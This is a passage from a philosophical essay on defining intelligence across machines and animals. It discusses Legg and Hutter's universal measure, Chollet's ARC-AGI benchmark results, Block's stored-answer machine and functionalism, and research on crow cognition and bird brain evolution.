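On the first machine, the specialist scores 0.25. The generalist scores 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), which is 0.325, so it ranks as more intelligent. On the second machine, the program for A is one bit shorter and the program for B is one bit longer. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.0625 + 0.03125), which is 0.475, so the order reverses even though neither agent has changed.

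Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, so mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as harmless. The change matters little for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but in this measure K is an exponent, so every extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

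Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one construction, an environment gives no reward ever again after a given agent's first action, and full reward forever after any other first action. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it carries 99.9 per cent of the weight. The agent then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that opens differently scores at least 0.999. Every other environment keeps a thousandth of its old weight, which is equivalent to making its program about ten bits longer.

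Leike and Hutter applied this to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. By definition, AIXI gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but it can score close to zero on another. They also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come close to the top score on some machine, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

One can fairly reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but no one has been able to say which machines are natural. One attempt looked at how easily universal machines can simulate each other, in the hope that the probabilities would settle on the simplest ones, but no stable distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

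I don't think the extreme cases matter most, because an agent that does well in nearly every environment will score well on any sensible reference machine. But an octopus and a dog are each good at some things and bad at others, like the specialist in the toy example, so the choice of machine could easily decide which scores higher. The reference machine is not part of any agent, so the measure is still neutral about mechanism, but it is less clearly neutral about species. On a machine with built-in instructions for faces and speech, environments full of people would have short programs and therefore more weight, and humans would score higher.

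Nobody can compute the measure. To know K for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and we can't always tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test has to approximate it. One approach is to generate environments at random, test the agent in each and weight the results. Legg and Hutter compare their definition to the mathematical definition of randomness, which no finite set of tests can fully check either. This seems a reasonable defence of a definition, though it doesn't help anyone compare the intelligence of an octopus and a dog.

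### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of one absolute scale of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that we learn little about a system's intelligence by testing its skill at a task. Engineers can produce skill without intelligence by building in knowledge of the task, as they did with Deep Blue, or by supplying an enormous amount of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

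Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. If two systems start with the same priors and get the same practice on tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

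Generalisation difficulty is how far the real task goes beyond the practice. In Chollet's example, a system learns in practice that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A system that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. To measure the difficulty, Chollet takes the shortest program that is perfect in practice, finds how much more code is needed to turn it into one that succeeds on the test, and divides this by the length of the shortest program that succeeds on the test. The result is 0 if practice already covers everything and close to 1 if it hardly helps. Since these lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, his measure, like universal intelligence, is uncomputable and depends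 somewhat on a reference machine.

A further version of the formula takes the system's starting state into account, so that developers get no credit for difficulty they removed in advance. To apply it, a researcher needs to know something about the inside of the system. A child and a program might play a game equally well but get very different scores because the program's designers had written in the strategy. Chollet's criterion is therefore not purely behavioural, but it still favours no mechanism, because the starting state could consist of synapses or code. A theory can meet the multiple realisability requirement and still mention what is inside a system, as long as it doesn't privilege one kind of inside.

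### Core knowledge and species-neutrality

Chollet thinks every learner has to begin with some assumptions. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that any two methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by giving simple environments more weight, while Chollet does so by considering only tasks that matter to humans.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people can run, swim and climb mountains, but they could not survive on Venus. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple mechanical rule.

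A fair comparison between people and machines should therefore give both the same starting assumptions. Chollet takes these from the theory of core knowledge in developmental psychology, which holds that humans are born with assumptions about objects (which persist and do not pass through each other), agents (which pursue goals), small numbers, and basic geometry. A good test would rely on these and avoid anything learned, such as words, arrows or pictures of cats.

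This does break species-neutrality, and Chollet says so openly: "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." He also writes that we would not even recognise intelligence in a system whose abilities had no overlap with ours. But he doesn't present his definition as the only true one, and he recommends human tasks because they are the only ones we can currently approach in a meaningful way. The formal definition leaves the range of tasks open, so a biologist could in principle choose tasks that octopuses need to do. Chollet also believes that humans share much of their core knowledge with other species, particularly other primates. I think his definition can be species-neutral, but his test is not.

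### The ARC-AGI results

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. According to *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the original set presupposed only part of core knowledge.

Developers beat the first version largely by using more computing power. The second, ARC-AGI-2, was meant to resist this, and the best entry in the 2025 competition scored only 24.03 per cent. The organisers, ARC Prize, released the results of the next competition on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25 per cent on the hidden puzzles and that four teams passed 85 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes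 another system, which scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. In this system, several copies of a language model write and test programs that might solve the puzzle, and another step then checks and revises their answers.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two scores for the same model. One is from the standard set-up, where the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The other is from a set-up with an adapter from the model's maker, which also lets the model keep its earlier reasoning.

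| Model | Date of report | Standard set-up | With the maker's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |

The September figures come from ARC Prize and the others from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI had seen a similar gap with an earlier model, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

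These results are impressive, but it's hard to say what they imply about intelligence in Chollet's sense. He wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than humans are born with, and language models have read a large part of the internet before they see their first puzzle. But the adults who provide the human baseline have decades of experience too, including, I assume, a fair number of computer games. The comparison of actions controls for practice within each game but not for what either side learned beforehand. A less noticed result may be closer to what Chollet had in mind. A model with only 76 million parameters, very few by current standards, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

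*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. ARC Prize replaces each version of its benchmark once systems do well on it, which suggests that the organisers do not regard any single version as definitive.

### One scale or many

Legg and Hutter's measure ranks every agent on one scale, which neutrality about mechanism doesn't obviously require. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two camps among AI researchers. Realists hold that intelligence is a single computational process in all systems, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, that we can understand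 each only in the setting where it developed, and that comparing intelligence across systems is impossible or meaningless.

Oldenburg and colleagues give both universal intelligence and ARC-AGI as examples of realism. ARC-AGI seems a doubtful example to me, since Chollet calls the goal of universal intelligence conceptually unsound and ties every score to a chosen range of tasks. Universal intelligence fits better, but it doesn't need all three claims. The measure doesn't depend on the process inside an agent, so an agent could come close to AIXI's score without working anything like AIXI. It does need the assumption that we can convert success in one environment into units of success in another.

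Pluralists reject this assumption. Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are plentiful and obstacles block the way. A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "planning a route" is our description and that the ant has no such problem. I find the realist more convincing here, because we can observe whether an ant or a person gets home. But that only lets us compare them at getting home, and doesn't tell us how much getting home should count relative to other tasks, such as opening a jar.

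Without weights, we could still call one agent more intelligent than another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens if we count every computable environment, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly its choices and punishes a rival for departing from them. So we have to leave some environments out or give some more weight than others. Either choice requires a judgement about what matters, which neutrality about mechanism doesn't settle.

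Pluralists also object to neutrality itself. Much of an octopus's neural processing takes place in its arms, and they argue that its intelligence belongs to the whole arrangement of body and surroundings. On this view, treating the body as an optional detail assumes that intelligence exists apart from it. This is a fair point against the claim that substrate doesn't matter. It has less force against the multiple realisability requirement, which only rules out settling the matter in advance. But it does raise the awkward question of which system we are measuring, as do the ARC-AGI-3 results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent without its earlier reasoning and 100 per cent with it, and on Legg and Hutter's definition those are two different agents.

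Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own problem. If every strategy that works in its own setting is a kind of intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word is no longer informative. Coelho Mollo's requirement of epistemic distinctiveness is meant to prevent this. His own proposal falls between the two camps. He asks about the generality, flexibility, goals and adaptivity of every system, but gives no common unit for the answers. We can therefore say that a dog's behaviour is more general than a chess program's without deciding how much fetching a stick is worth relative to winning at chess.

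## Block's stored-answer machine: why behaviour may not be enough

Legg and Hutter's score and Coelho Mollo's four features both depend only on what a system does. Legg and Hutter accepted that a machine could earn its score from a huge store of prepared answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued that such a machine would have no intelligence, however well it behaved.

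Block calls his position psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being more intelligent than someone else.

### The view that Block attacks

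Block wanted to refute the best behavioural account available, so he began by improving the usual one. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages for a fixed time with a person and a machine, both out of sight. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

If intelligence simply is passing this test, the test can never be wrong, and it makes no sense to ask whether a machine failed for some irrelevant reason. Human judges can also be mistaken. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. It had no intelligence, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical.

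Block therefore drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without circularity. He also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, still has the capacity. On the resulting view, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

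This version avoids the objections that defeated behaviourism about pain. A good actor can behave exactly as if he were in pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly and indefinitely without being intelligent. Philosophers who had given up behaviourism about pain could therefore still hold it about intelligence, and Block thought many people in AI did.

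### The machine

Block's counterexample relies on the fact that only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. In principle, a large team with enough time and money could list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what one particular person would say, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

The machine stores the result as a tree. Suppose the judge opens with "Do you like the sea?" The machine finds that sentence at the top of the tree and prints the one reply stored beneath it, perhaps "Only from a deckchair." If the judge then types "Why?", the machine moves down to the entry for "Why?" after that exchange and prints the reply stored there. A different second remark would have led to a different branch. The machine only looks up stored replies, yet it can respond sensibly to whatever the judge types.

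Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun and put it there. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his games are no evidence of his own talent. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its information processing would be just as elementary.

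The argument extends beyond typing. An intelligent creature's eyes could deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Block therefore thinks a robot could in principle store a response to every sequence of sensations. The argument bears on Coelho Mollo's characterisation because the robot would act appropriately in many circumstances, apparently in pursuit of goals. It would even look adaptive, because each stored response can take into account the whole history that precedes it.

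### Could such a machine exist?

Even if the judge had only 100 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 40 turns, the tree would have 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, branches, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real judges have far more choice. Block considers a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that the judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different things at a single turn, even under rules that exclude most gibberish. For 50 exchanges, that gives a tree with more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ nodes.

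In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, another computer scientist, Stuart Shieber (2014), calculated the longest conversation that the largest conceivable store could cover. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, which gives about 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles nearly 17 times every second. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit far smaller than a proton), would hold about 2⁶¹⁰ bits, so it could cover a conversation of about 37 seconds (610 ÷ 16.7).

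Signals also take time to cross the store, which lowers Shieber's limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would cover only 5.6 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times older would add little more than half a second to the original figure. Shieber concludes that the machine is no objection to treating a pass in the Turing test as sufficient for intelligence.

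Block had already answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence *is* the capacity for sensible conversation, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, including things that nobody could build. That seems right, but the machine doesn't refute the weaker claim that anything which actually passes a long test is intelligent. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing as claiming only this. Shieber's calculation defends the weaker claim well against lookup tables, but not against an undiscovered method that needs few resources.

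The calculation also casts doubt on a suggestion at the end of Block's reply. He thinks a variant of the machine might be feasible if it used the 850 words of Basic English, copied some of ELIZA's tricks and aimed only to match ordinary people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. But 850 words still make about 10²⁹ strings of ten words, and a judge could type any of them. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to shrink the tree substantially without doing serious research on language and reasoning. A program that came out of such research might no longer be clearly unintelligent.

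### Contrived cases and longer conversations

Coelho Mollo also points out that the laws of nature rule the machine out, and he doubts that intuitions about such outlandish cases should carry much weight. This is a fair defence when combined with his view that a working guide may fail in contrived cases. It also answers a challenge from Block, who says that a behavioural account might be justified as part of a fruitful scientific theory, but that nobody had given any reason to expect one to be fruitful. Coelho Mollo at least tries to give a reason, by showing how the notion would help people who study animals and machines.

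If behaviour is only a symptom of intelligence, though, the characterisation doesn't tell us what it is a symptom of. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) takes a similar line more explicitly. It recommends behavioural tests for finding out about internal processing, and concedes that some of them would not catch Block's robot, which could have stored the right answers to a test of whether it understands that other people hold false beliefs.

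One could also object that the machine can converse for an hour only because somebody prepared an hour's worth of replies, whereas a person can go on indefinitely. Block answers that nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. The critic will say that a person could carry on if death and fatigue didn't interfere. Block agrees, but he points out that this reply depends on what a person's language-processing mechanisms would do with unlimited memory and steady motivation, and a behaviourist can't appeal to those mechanisms.

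Multiplication shows why the critic is nonetheless on to something. A child who has memorised the times tables up to 12 and a child who knows long multiplication may get the same marks on a test that stops at 12 × 12. Both have limits, but more paper extends the second child's reach and does nothing for the first. The difference is real, and it lies in how each child gets the answer. So the objection identifies what is wrong with the machine, but it supports psychologism and gives the behaviourist no help. (Small neural networks trained on arithmetic can differ in the same way.)

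McDermott is the only one of these critics to question whether the machine is unintelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. Software engineers often speed up programs by working out results in advance and storing them. If they automated this for the whole program, they would end up with Block's table without a team of writers having composed the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the optimised version with them too.

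There is no sharp line between looking up an answer and working it out, since every program could store a little more and compute a little less, but that doesn't make the two extremes alike. An optimisation can preserve a program's outputs while removing the intermediate steps that, on Block's view, made it intelligent. But anyone who objects to the stored-answer machine for this reason needs to explain which steps matter.

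### Conditions on what happens inside

A modest repair is to limit how much a system may store. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports David Dowe's proposal that a machine must also have a compressed representation of its subject, which the table lacks. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that the table's resource requirements grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives every physical system a graded "intelligence density". A table that covers 100-word conversations in a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of practically zero.

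Block considers a version of this repair that the philosopher Daniel Dennett put to him, which defines intelligence as sensible conversation without an exponential explosion of search. He replies that anyone who adds this condition has conceded his point, because it is a condition on internal processing. He also sees a dilemma. Some version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human beings might not qualify if it has to be avoided altogether, because our own methods may also become explosive on long enough tasks.

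Functionalists propose a more ambitious repair, a functional criterion that requires the right causal relations among a system's internal states. Block illustrates this with a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents, takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents), and has two internal states.

| Coin | In state S₁ | In state S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Release nothing and go to S₂ | Release a Coke and go to S₁ |
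| Dime | Release a Coke and stay in S₁ | Release a Coke and a nickel, and go to S₁ |

S₂ is in effect the state of having received five cents. An engineer could build the machine from gears. A nickel turns a wheel by one notch and a dime turns it by two. The wheel rests at zero in S₁ and at one notch in S₂. Reaching the second notch releases a drink, reaching the third also opens the nickel chute, and a spring then returns the wheel to zero.

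Another engineer could use a relay, which is a switch worked by an electric current. The relay is off in S₁ and on in S₂. If the relay is off, a nickel turns it on. If the relay is on, the nickel's pulse releases a drink and turns it off. A dime always releases a drink. If the relay is on, the dime also opens the nickel chute and turns the relay off. The two machines share no interesting physical property, but both satisfy every entry in the table.

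A third engineer could copy Block's method and store a list of every possible sequence of up to 20 coins, along with what to release after each. The list would have over two million entries, compared with four in the table above, and the machine would stop working at the twenty-first coin. Nobody could tell the three machines apart by using them for the first 20 coins, so they would be equivalent under a behavioural criterion limited to those coins. A functional criterion can separate the list from the other two.

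A system satisfies a machine table only if inputs it did not receive would also have led to the states and outputs the table gives for them. In *What is functionalism?*, Block (1996) imagines shouting "one" at a bucket of water twice and pairing the water's physical condition at each moment with a state of a simple counting machine. The pairing fits the table for those two inputs, but it does not show that the bucket realises the machine, because it leaves open what the bucket would have done if the input had been different.

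### Chauvinism, liberalism and the China brain

A functional criterion excludes the stored-answer machine only if the theorist chooses the right functional description. The machine has internal states, since at each moment it is at some point in its tree. But those states don't interact the way a belief about rain interacts with a desire to stay dry. The theorist therefore has to say how much interaction to require, and Block had argued three years earlier that there is no good answer.

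A theory that requires too little leads to liberalism, which means granting minds to things that lack them. For example, on a very simple theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Block points out that a simple device with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" could have two states related in this way, yet it would feel no pain.

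Block's more famous example is the China brain. Suppose that a table described your whole mental organisation, and that the government of China agreed to realise it for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and one small job. For example, when the satellites overhead display the letter G and a certain input arrives, one person might press a certain button and then have the display changed to M. The radios connect the population to an artificial body, which behaves as you would. Block doubts that this system has any mental states, and especially that there is anything it is like to be it. He does not accept that its slowness disqualifies it, because we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography.

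Size is a problem here too. As Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the system would need at least 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ people. The number is so large for much the same reason as before, because the table needs an entry for every combination of state and input. Intuitions about a billion people may not apply to a population of that size. Block can again reply that the system is possible in principle, but then the example, like the stored-answer machine, bears on definitions and tells us little about real systems.

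A theory that requires too much is chauvinist. Suppose it takes its table from the best scientific psychology of human beings, down to the details of how we store memories and draw inferences. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, read our philosophy journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology reflects different design choices. Their brains might use less memory and more computation than ours, for example. Under this criterion they would have no minds, which seems absurd.

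Inputs and outputs raise the same difficulty. A table that mentions nerve impulses excludes machines, and one that mentions arms and legs excludes snakes. If the table only numbers the inputs and outputs, almost anything could satisfy it. Block's example is a rich sheik who takes over the economy of Bolivia and arranges its credits and debits to match the organisation of his own mind. A psychology that covered all thinking creatures might escape the dilemma, but Block sees no way of knowing whether such a science is possible. He thinks the argument shifts the burden of proof to the functionalist but does not refute functionalism.

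The China brain is a bigger problem for functionalism about sensation than for a functional criterion for intelligence. Block says that if such a system matched our scientific psychology, there would be good reason to credit it with memories and beliefs, and the only doubt would be about what it feels. An intelligence researcher can set that doubt aside, but still has to decide how much functional detail the criterion should require. Any machine table excludes some systems, and the Martians show how easily a fine-grained one can include only creatures like us.

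### What the requirement loses

Psychologism looks like chauvinism at first, since it lets us deny that something is intelligent on the basis of its internal processing. Block has a good answer. He also discusses the Martians in the 1981 paper, and says that refusing to call them intelligent because they process information differently would be "crude human chauvinism". He rules out one kind of processing, which leaves open that countless other kinds would do. To the complaint that he is merely favouring creatures like us, he replies that the machine's fault is that its processing lacks "richness", not that it differs from ours.

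Block's machine does not weaken the structural reading of the multiple realisability requirement, because neurons, relays or a billion people with radios could all look up replies in a tree, and all could also produce them by a richer process. But it narrows the functional reading, which has to exclude at least one internal organisation, the lookup tree.

That loss seems acceptable, because rejecting one kind of mechanism is not the same as privileging one. It is a little uncomfortable that the rejection comes from an imaginary case and not from research, but no real system could hold an hour's conversation by looking up stored answers. The exclusion has practical effects in partial cases, such as a chatbot that may have memorised some answers and worked out others.

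Richness is hard to define, and Block admits he can only guess that it involves general principles of learning and problem-solving. The vending machines suggest that, at a minimum, a system should reuse the same internal states in different circumstances, which the list of coin sequences does not do. Block would probably find this condition too weak. He describes a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thinks it arguably isn't intelligent, although it escapes the explosion and reuses the same equations. He concedes that his argument for this is incomplete, and the verdict is much less obvious than in the case of the table. The simulated particles affect one another as yours do, so the simulation may have the organisation that a functionalist cares about.

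## Crows: flexible behaviour without a layered cortex

Block's stored-answer machine and his Martians are imaginary, so arguments about them depend on intuitions. Crows are real, and they behave intelligently without a layered neocortex, the part of the brain that scientists long took to be the seat of intelligence. Coelho Mollo's proposal lacks a worked case of different realisers, and crows are an obvious place to look for one.

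### Three experiments

In Tübingen, three carrion crows learned to call a set number of times on request. Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2024), in *Crows “count” the number of self-generated vocalizations*, showed each bird a coloured numeral or played it a sound that stood for a number from one to four. The crow had to call that many times and then peck an "enter" key, and it got a reward only if the number was right. The team put chance at one in seven, and all three birds did better than that for every number, whether they saw the signal or heard it.

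When the crows got the number wrong, they were usually out by one, and their mistakes became larger and more frequent as the number rose. Humans and other animals make the same pattern of errors when they estimate a quantity without counting. Liao and colleagues therefore credit the crows with an "approximate number system", which falls short of counting with number words.

The crows also seemed to plan ahead. They took longer to start when they were about to call more times. From the delay and the sound of the first call, a computer program could predict the total about 55 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. When a crow gave the wrong number, its first call still tended to match the number requested, so it had apparently started with the right plan and lost track while calling.

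*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019) reports a harder test of planning, in a species that uses tools in the wild. Each crow was given a short stick. In separate compartments, hidden from one another by a wooden screen, were a tube containing a stone, a tube containing another stick, and a platform that held meat and would collapse under the weight of a stone. The crow had to take its stick to the tube with the stone, pull the stone out, carry it to the platform and drop it. For the later birds, the team also counted it as a mistake if a crow carried its tool to one apparatus, looked, and then moved to the other, so those birds had to decide where to go before they set off.

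Eleven crows tried this version of the problem first. Four reached the pass mark of 16 correct out of 20 with no more than five errors, and four more reached it within 43 trials. A bird choosing between the two tubes at random would score 16 or more in about one of every 170 sets of 20 trials. Only four of the eleven solved the reverse problem, in which a crow used a stone to get a stick. In another experiment, the birds sometimes had to ignore both hidden tools and take a stone straight to the food. Four of eight managed this, one only after 69 trials. All the birds had a good deal of training beforehand, so the results show what some crows can do after practice and are weak evidence of what a typical crow does unprompted.

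Other results on planning in the crow family are less secure. *Time in mind* reports that eight scrub-jays learned that one room provided breakfast and another did not. When the experimenters unexpectedly gave them food to hide one evening, the birds put about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other. But according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, the result did not replicate in another species, the Canada jay.

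A third experiment shows why it is risky to infer the process from the performance. In *Learned precision tool use in carrion crows*, Moll, Würzler and Nieder (2025) taught three carrion crows, which don't habitually use tools, to rake a pellet out of a clear box with a 13-centimetre stick. Over about 9,000 trials, their movements became more consistent and each bird developed its own technique. When the stick slid past the pellet, they usually regained control in 183 to 395 milliseconds. Moll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, which means repeating whatever earned a reward, could produce this skill by itself, even though it looks like understanding. Sugasawa's (2025) commentary, *Stick dexterity in carrion crows*, adds that the flat, horizontal set-up made the task easier for birds that don't naturally use tools.

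Crows clearly have Coelho Mollo's four features. They cope with tasks as different as calling on cue and fishing for food, they adjust when something goes wrong, they use indirect means to get food, and they learn. Finding out whether they do this the way people do requires studying their brains.

### A small forebrain with many neurons

The neocortex is the outer sheet of a mammal's forebrain, and its neurons lie in six layers. It is part of a larger region called the pallium, which all vertebrates have. In birds, most of the pallium consists of clusters of neurons called nuclei, which lack these layers.

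Because birds lack a layered cortex, anatomists in the first half of the twentieth century assumed that these animals acted largely on reflex and could never learn what mammals learn easily, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*. The anatomists had treated one mechanism as the mark of intelligence, which led them to a false prediction about behaviour. The multiple realisability requirement exists to prevent this kind of mistake. The lesson holds even if crow brains turn out to work much as ours do, because nobody could have known that in advance.

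Bird brains are also small. Onur Güntürkün, who studies them at Ruhr University Bochum, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Part of the explanation came in 2016, when Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. They broke brain tissue down into a liquid with free-floating cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples, and used a stain to tell neurons from other cells.

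Songbirds (including crows) and parrots have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has roughly 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, while a capuchin monkey's weighs about 52 grams and has roughly 1.1 billion in the cortex. These birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* compares neuron counts in the pallium and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Mammals have about one neuron in the pallium for every four in the cerebellum, songbirds have about equal numbers, and parrots have 1.6 in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum.

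A count of neurons leaves out what the neurons do, and recordings from crows fill in some of this. Most come from the nidopallium caudolaterale, or NCL, an area towards the back of the bird pallium that is involved in decisions and control. The Transmitter's *Number-associated neurons help crows link values to symbols* explains that some neurons there respond to particular numbers. Researchers had previously found such neurons only in the prefrontal cortex of primates. Crows and primates last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago.

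Crows also seem able to make simple decisions without a layered cortex. *Crows Can Make Decisions Based on Visual Information at Lightning Speed* (Bassi, 2026) describes an experiment in which two crows watched a cloud of moving dots, some drifting at random, and reported whether the rest were going left or right. The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026) reports that they were accurate and took half as long as primates, including humans.

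The usual explanation of such decisions in primates is that neurons accumulate evidence up to a limit. Suppose each instant of watching adds a point for the direction in which most dots seem to be moving, and the animal decides when one side is ten points ahead. Noisier dots make the lead grow more slowly, so the decision takes longer. Schmidbauer (2026), in *Neurons in the Crow NCL Accumulate Evidence During Rapid Decision-Making*, reports neurons in crows that accumulate evidence in this way. So crows and primates may run the same procedure at different speeds. Crows could decide faster by collecting evidence faster or by requiring a smaller lead, though the latter would normally reduce accuracy somewhat.

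### Similar circuits from different cells

Researchers have long disputed whether birds and mammals inherited these abilities from a common ancestor. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the wiring of bird brains and found circuits much like those of the neocortex in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge. He concluded that both groups had inherited these circuits. Decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that the two had evolved separately.

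In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that bear on this. They used methods that show which genes, or which switches for genes, are active in individual cells. The genes active in a neuron largely determine its type, so researchers can use these profiles to compare cells across species.

Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues followed neurons in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos to see when and where each type forms. The mature circuits were very similar, as Karten had said, but their neurons had formed at different times, in a different order and in different regions, as Puelles had said. The neurons also used different sets of genes to develop into their mature types. According to *Birds have developed complex brains independently of mammals*, a statement from Ikerbasque, the Basque research foundation that employs García-Moreno, the team concluded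 that the circuits arose by convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, built an atlas of cell types in the chicken pallium and compared it with those of mice and reptiles. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were mostly of the same types in all these animals. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had stayed similar in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but had diverged in most of the rest of the pallium. One exception was the mesopallium, a part of the chicken pallium where neurons resembled those in the deep layers of mammalian cortex. Neurons from two separate parts of the pallium also came to use similar genes late in their growth, which shows that where a neuron starts out does not always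 determine what it becomes.

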